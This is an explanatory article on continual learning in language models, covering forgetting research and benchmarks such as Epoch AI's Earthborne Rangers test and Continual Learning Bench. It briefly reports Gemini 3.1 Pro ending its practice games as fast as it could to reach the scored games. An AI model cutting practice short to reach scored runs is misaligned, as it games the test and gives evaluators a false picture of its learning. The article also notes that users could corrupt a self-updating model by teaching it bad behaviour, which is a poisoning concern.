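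Behrouz and colleagues adapted two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, by making different parts update at different speeds and pretraining the models on 15 billion more tokens. The models then learned to sort texts into categories, such as types of banking question, that were introduced gradually. The three datasets had 70, 77 and 150 categories. The adapted models were more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, ordinary in-context learning and a method that used a separate classifier.

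The full Hope design was worse than a transformer at finding exact details in long texts. On one test with several items hidden in 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8%, while the transformer scored 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so the different update speeds alone did not cause the problem.

### How much learning the tests cover

Experiments published in the second half of 2026 further reduced forgetting. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) times replay by how much the weights have changed rather than by training steps, because the same number of steps can change a model a little or a lot. This reduced forgetting in models with 0.6 billion to 13 billion weights. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fits new material to skills the model already has. This lowered the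 paper's measure of forgetting from 42.4 points to 7.1 on one series of mathematics tasks, in a model with 3 billion weights.

The sequences in these experiments are still short or consist of very small pieces of knowledge.

| Work | Number of weights | What the model learned in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, LoRA and sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 passages |
| *RL's Razor* | 3 billion and 7 billion | One task |
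| Lai and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 7 billion | Seven tasks |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation | 7 billion | Three tasks |
| Behrouz and colleagues, different update speeds | 3 billion and 8 billion | 70 to 150 categories |

An employee may learn hundreds of procedures over several years, and none of these tests includes nearly that many tasks. The models tested are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models may forget less, but small losses add up over a longer sequence of tasks. If each new task removed 2% of what remained of an old skill, 87% would be left after seven tasks and only 13% after 100.

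Companies mostly update deployed models by releasing new versions, which lets them test for lost skills before users notice. Lampinen thinks companies don't update more often partly because of cost and the difficulty of maintaining different weights for different users. If these problems can be solved, it might be enough for a model to write notes, look them up later and distil the useful ones into its weights. He also thinks AI may need a more gradual transition between short-term and long-term learning, closer to the brain's.

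Even if current models stopped forgetting, their earlier learning still wouldn't reliably help them learn a new field quickly, which Lampinen regards as the larger weakness.

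## Learning a board game by playing it

Continual learning involves getting better at a job by doing it, as a good employee does, as well as keeping old skills. Language models usually keep the same weights after release, so they can improve on the job only by recording their experience and using it.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts researchers' disagreement about how hard this is to achieve. In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck for general intelligence and predicted that nobody would remove it within a few years. Sutskever agreed some months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought no special solution was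 necessary, because larger versions of existing systems would eventually achieve something indistinguishable from human learning.

### Ten attempts at the same adventure

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests this ability in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* by making models play the opening of the same board game adventure again and again. In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. Nearly everything happens on cards, so poor vision shouldn't hold a model back. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play the tested part once.

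Under the current rules, a run goes as follows:

1. The model receives a shortened rulebook. It can look up the full rules, the cards and a map, but it has to discover for itself which 21 objectives count.
2. It builds a deck of cards and plays the first five in-game days of the campaign.
3. It does this ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. The model knows this from the start.
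4. Whenever the record of play reaches 250,000 tokens, a summary replaces it, a step called compaction. The model can also write notes in a set of files.

These models can carry lessons from one playthrough to the next only through summaries and notes. A single playthrough usually involves several compactions, so ten playthroughs produce millions of tokens, far more than fit in a prompt.

### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

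Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July 2026 in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. At that time, models played the game 10 or 30 times, and their score was the average of the last fifth of these playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. Their results were reasonable for beginners, as Epoch AI guessed that new players would get between 0 and 8 objectives on their first attempt. They also did better than the previous year's models, but only because they started from a higher level.

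The models' main tactical mistake was mismanaging fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so the deck is the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards all at once. A good player deals with dangerous animals and obstacles before going after an objective. The models often rushed ahead and lost cards they could have kept.

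| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If a deck of 24 cards loses one card each round in addition to the fatigue, it lasts

24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

rounds. For the two models this gives 24/3.1, or 7.7. Reducing their fatigue to the expert's level would have almost doubled the time they had for objectives.

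The models also tried too few decks. Decks fall roughly into 32 types, based on four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, and the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst. Each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some never changed type, although most playthroughs were for practice and one would expect a player to try many types. Claude Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. In the last four practice games of its long run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended play as quickly as it could to get to the scored games.

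Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models all the advice an experienced player could think of, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but still fell well below the expert. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and gave exact steps, helped more.

Epoch AI took the results as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what their training covered, and thought focused training could probably improve their play. The evidence was thin, with only one to three runs per model. Memory settings also affected scores a great deal. In August, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's maximum. The lower limit reduced Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. Each difference is about as large as the benefit of the first strategy guide.

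### People under the same rules

The expert's score came from one person's memory of a recent game, so Epoch AI ran a proper comparison from mid-July to mid-August. It recruited 15 people, some of whom had played the game before, through its researchers' personal and professional networks. The participants used a text interface built on the same game engine, received almost the same information as the models, and were strongly encouraged not to search the internet. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and another 25% for reaching 15.

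Two people dropped out early, and the best of the others achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch AI had labelled the first bonus "better than AI", which suggests that models that summer were performing below the level needed to earn it.

The comparison between people and models isn't exact. Human participants could stop before the tenth playthrough if they announced in advance which two games would count, and the group was small and not a random sample of the public. But people and models had the same basic task of finding out what works in an unfamiliar game and remembering it.

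### One overpowered card

Scores rose sharply in September with GPT-6 Astra, which achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI profile page of one of the researchers behind the test. It did so by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently.

This was legal, and the best human participant had relied on the same card. Earlier models had used it too, but not to its full potential. On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from the reference material, because a test that depends on one trick measures little of what else a player has learned. Astra's place on the leaderboard comes from runs without the card.

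One objection to the ban is that finding the strongest card in the game is a good example of learning, and Epoch changed the rules after a model had found it. Epoch regretted having to make the change retroactively. It checked several other leading models and found that the ban had no significant effect on their scores, so the earlier results are probably still comparable.

Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. That statement doesn't distinguish between games played with and without the card.

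### What practice adds

A high score doesn't show that a model learned by playing. It might have spotted the powerful card while reading the card list before its first game. Epoch AI therefore introduced a learning score in late July:

learning score = better of the last two games after practice − better of two games with no practice.

In the second part, a new run of the same model gets only two playthroughs and is told to score as highly as possible straight away.

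Using the better of two games on both sides of a comparison keeps luck from being mistaken for learning. Suppose a model never improves and is equally likely to get 6 or 10 objectives in each game. It averages 8 per game, but the better of two games averages 9, because the model gets 10 in at least one of them three times out of four. Comparing that average with the result of a single first game would wrongly suggest a gain of one objective.

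People can't forget what they have learned and start again, so their learning score compares their last two games with their first two. This could exaggerate their progress if they used the early games only to explore, but the records of play show that they tried in earnest from the beginning.

In July the models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives, almost a quarter of the total, from having ten playthroughs instead of two. This was in one experimental setting, and the largest of several results is often partly luck. Other leading models gained two to three objectives. Runs with 18 playthroughs had shown little improvement over those with ten, but Epoch AI dropped them in September, before it reported the gain for Opus 5.5.

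With a few weeks of 2026 left, a gain of this size is hardly the satisfying solution Douglas predicted. But progress from no measurable learning to a gain of two to five objectives in about three months is faster than Patel's forecast suggested.

Progress from one model to the next can be much faster than this. Until recently, leading models could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire. By October 2026 they won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, according to Epoch AI's summary of its results. That improvement came from newer models, whereas the learning score measures what a single model gains from its own experience.

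### The auditor's objections

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to review the July version. The auditor called the game extremely well constructed but doubted that the test gave models a fair chance to learn. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes, which they often filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

| Suggestion | Epoch's answer |
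|---|---|
| Switch off notes or summaries to see how much they contribute | Used the two-playthrough runs instead, which involve far fewer of both |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the skill |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they cost a lot and had little effect |
| Warn agents before a compaction and time it to fit the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the skill |
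| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, because customers would normally use each company's own method |

A run with two playthroughs has less experience to record as well as fewer notes, so the learning score can't show whether the notes or summaries caused any improvement. Epoch AI judged that the game would be impractical to play without either.

Most of the other disagreements are about what the test should measure. Regularly reminding a model to tidy its notes might show how much it could learn with help. Without reminders, the test shows how well the model manages by itself, which matters more to an employer who wants it to work unsupervised. Epoch accepts that its scores probably understate the most that models could learn.

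### Six kinds of work

*Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026, takes a similar approach to tasks closer to paid work. It comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI. An agent works through a sequence of related problems in one of six fields:

- fixing bugs in two software projects
- finding the radio channels in use in a frequency band
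- estimating survival rates for a fictional disease
- answering questions about a database
- playing poker
- forecasting sales for a furniture retailer

Each sequence contains between 12 and 120 problems that share a hidden structure, such as the habits of a particular poker opponent, that general knowledge doesn't reveal. For each task, two or three experts checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

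The benchmark measures learning by running each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a fresh start for every problem. The difference is the gain. To compare fields with different scoring systems, the researchers divide it by the room for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. Dividing by the possible gain makes it possible to compare a strong model that has little room to improve with a weaker one that has more.

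### Forty questions about a database

In the database task, experience can first help an agent and then mislead it. The agent has to answer 40 questions about Amazon product reviews without being told how the data is organised. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used)/15, and a wrong one scores zero.

1. At first the agent has to explore. The names are obscure, and the three product groups follow different conventions. Electronics prices are in cents, for example, while the other prices are in dollars.
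2. Question 8 asks how many electronics reviews come from verified purchases. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and earns 0.93. Without that memory, it would need two or three and earn 0.87 or 0.80.
3. After question 20, the database changes. Electronics prices move to a new column, but the old column is still there with outdated figures. A query that worked before still runs and now gives the wrong answer.
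4. The agent has to notice which of its old findings no longer apply and keep the rest.

An agent that sticks too closely to what it remembers therefore does worse in the second half. According to *Continual Learning Bench*, agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

### Plain context against memory systems

The simplest way for a system to remember is to keep the full history in the prompt and rely on in-context learning. Other systems try to store only what is useful. A notepad agent writes its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step, while ACE updates a playbook of lessons after every problem. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, keep one long conversation and summarise it as it grows.

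In late November 2026, the leaderboard of *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the 12 systems from the original study. The table shows the eight that use Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The score compares each system with GPT-5.4 without memory, and the gain compares it with its own performance without memory.

| Memory | Model | Score | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
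| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Keeping the full history gave the highest score with both models. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained more from experience than the full history did, but it started and ended with lower scores. The margins of error in the original study were several percentage points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

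Results also varied by field. Claude Code captured 65% of the possible gain in sales forecasting. Sonnet with the full history learned almost nothing from poker, although its opponents followed fixed rules. One opponent calls every bet and never bluffs, so a player who notices this can bet heavily on every strong hand.

The leaderboard covers the models of spring 2026, which also failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers. It has no entries for the leading models of late 2026 and no human scores, though Snorkel AI is working on a human comparison.

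In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, the benchmark's lead author, Asawa (2026), warned that sequences of this length may favour keeping the full history. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers don't fit in a prompt, so a model has to select what to keep.

### Lessons lost and lessons ignored

Asawa described two typical failures. In the sales task, an agent decided from its score that a forecast was too high and lowered it. Judging by the next score, the new forecast seemed too low. The agent then returned to its first forecast instead of trying a value in between, as if it had forgotten why it had made the change. In the disease task, an agent had useful information in its notes but wrongly dismissed it as belonging to a different study.

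These failures correspond to stability and plasticity, the two sides of the trade-off that French described for small networks. *Continual Learning Bench* measures stability by an agent's gain on the first problem after conditions change, which depends on how much it can still use from before. It measures plasticity by the gain on later problems, which depends on how quickly the agent adapts. Sonnet with a notepad was best at carrying old lessons over but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with the full history adapted, but kept almost none of its advantage when conditions changed. Fixed weights therefore don't guarantee stability, because an agent can fail to use a lesson that is still in its prompt.

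### Twelve hours on a task

Other experiments have found clearer signs of improvement. ByteDance's Seed research team gave agents 134 real-world tasks and 12 hours to work on them. In *EdgeBench* (2026), average performance closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β],

where t is the time in hours, S_max is the level that performance approaches, t_mid is the time needed to get halfway there, and β controls the shape of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max is 0.55, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. The formula gives 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve.

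Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both improved steadily in this test, although neither got better at Earthborne Rangers. One possible reason is that an agent with more time can keep correcting the same piece of work. A rising curve could reflect these corrections or learning that would help with the next task, and the gain and the learning score are meant to measure the latter.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether experience helps with later tasks. They put 13 agents powered by Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated desert island for 30 hours without a goal, according to UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*. Six of the agents discovered that a block flies further if they release it while jumping. When the researchers set specific tasks, such as moving as many objects as possible to the highest peak, the agents generally did better than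 identical models that had not been on the island. The island agents explored more freely than the models that kept playing the same deck, perhaps because they had no score to pursue.

### Notes or new weights?

The improvement on EBR-bench came from better notes and summaries, with no change to a model's weights during play. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice, which supports Lambert's view that scaling may be enough. Notes are also practical, because a person can read, correct or delete them, and a company can serve every customer with the same weights.

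However, notes contain only the information the model selected. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra did far better at unfamiliar games when it could keep its earlier reasoning as well as its notes. Some skills are also hard to put into words. The first strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers contained an expert's advice, but the models still played much worse than the expert.

Training could in principle build such skills into the weights, but it carries the risk of forgetting. Transformer also warns that if the model updated itself after each conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could gradually undo its original training. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and limits the changes to a small memory module, which updates its own weights when something surprising happens.

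Asawa favours learning in the weights but questions the habit of adding it to a finished model. Developers could instead train a model from the start to be good at learning, then let it keep updating its weights after release, though this is still a research proposal. The first round of *Continual Learning Bench* included no system that updates its weights, so it can't show whether such a system would do better than one that keeps notes.

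Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a broader redesign in March 2026, in which a controller would coordinate two systems, one that learns by observation and one that learns by action. In a board game, a player could learn what usually happens after a move by watching, and test whether a plan works by trying it. The controller would have to decide when to stop relying on a familiar deck and try another, which the models of July 2026 rarely did.
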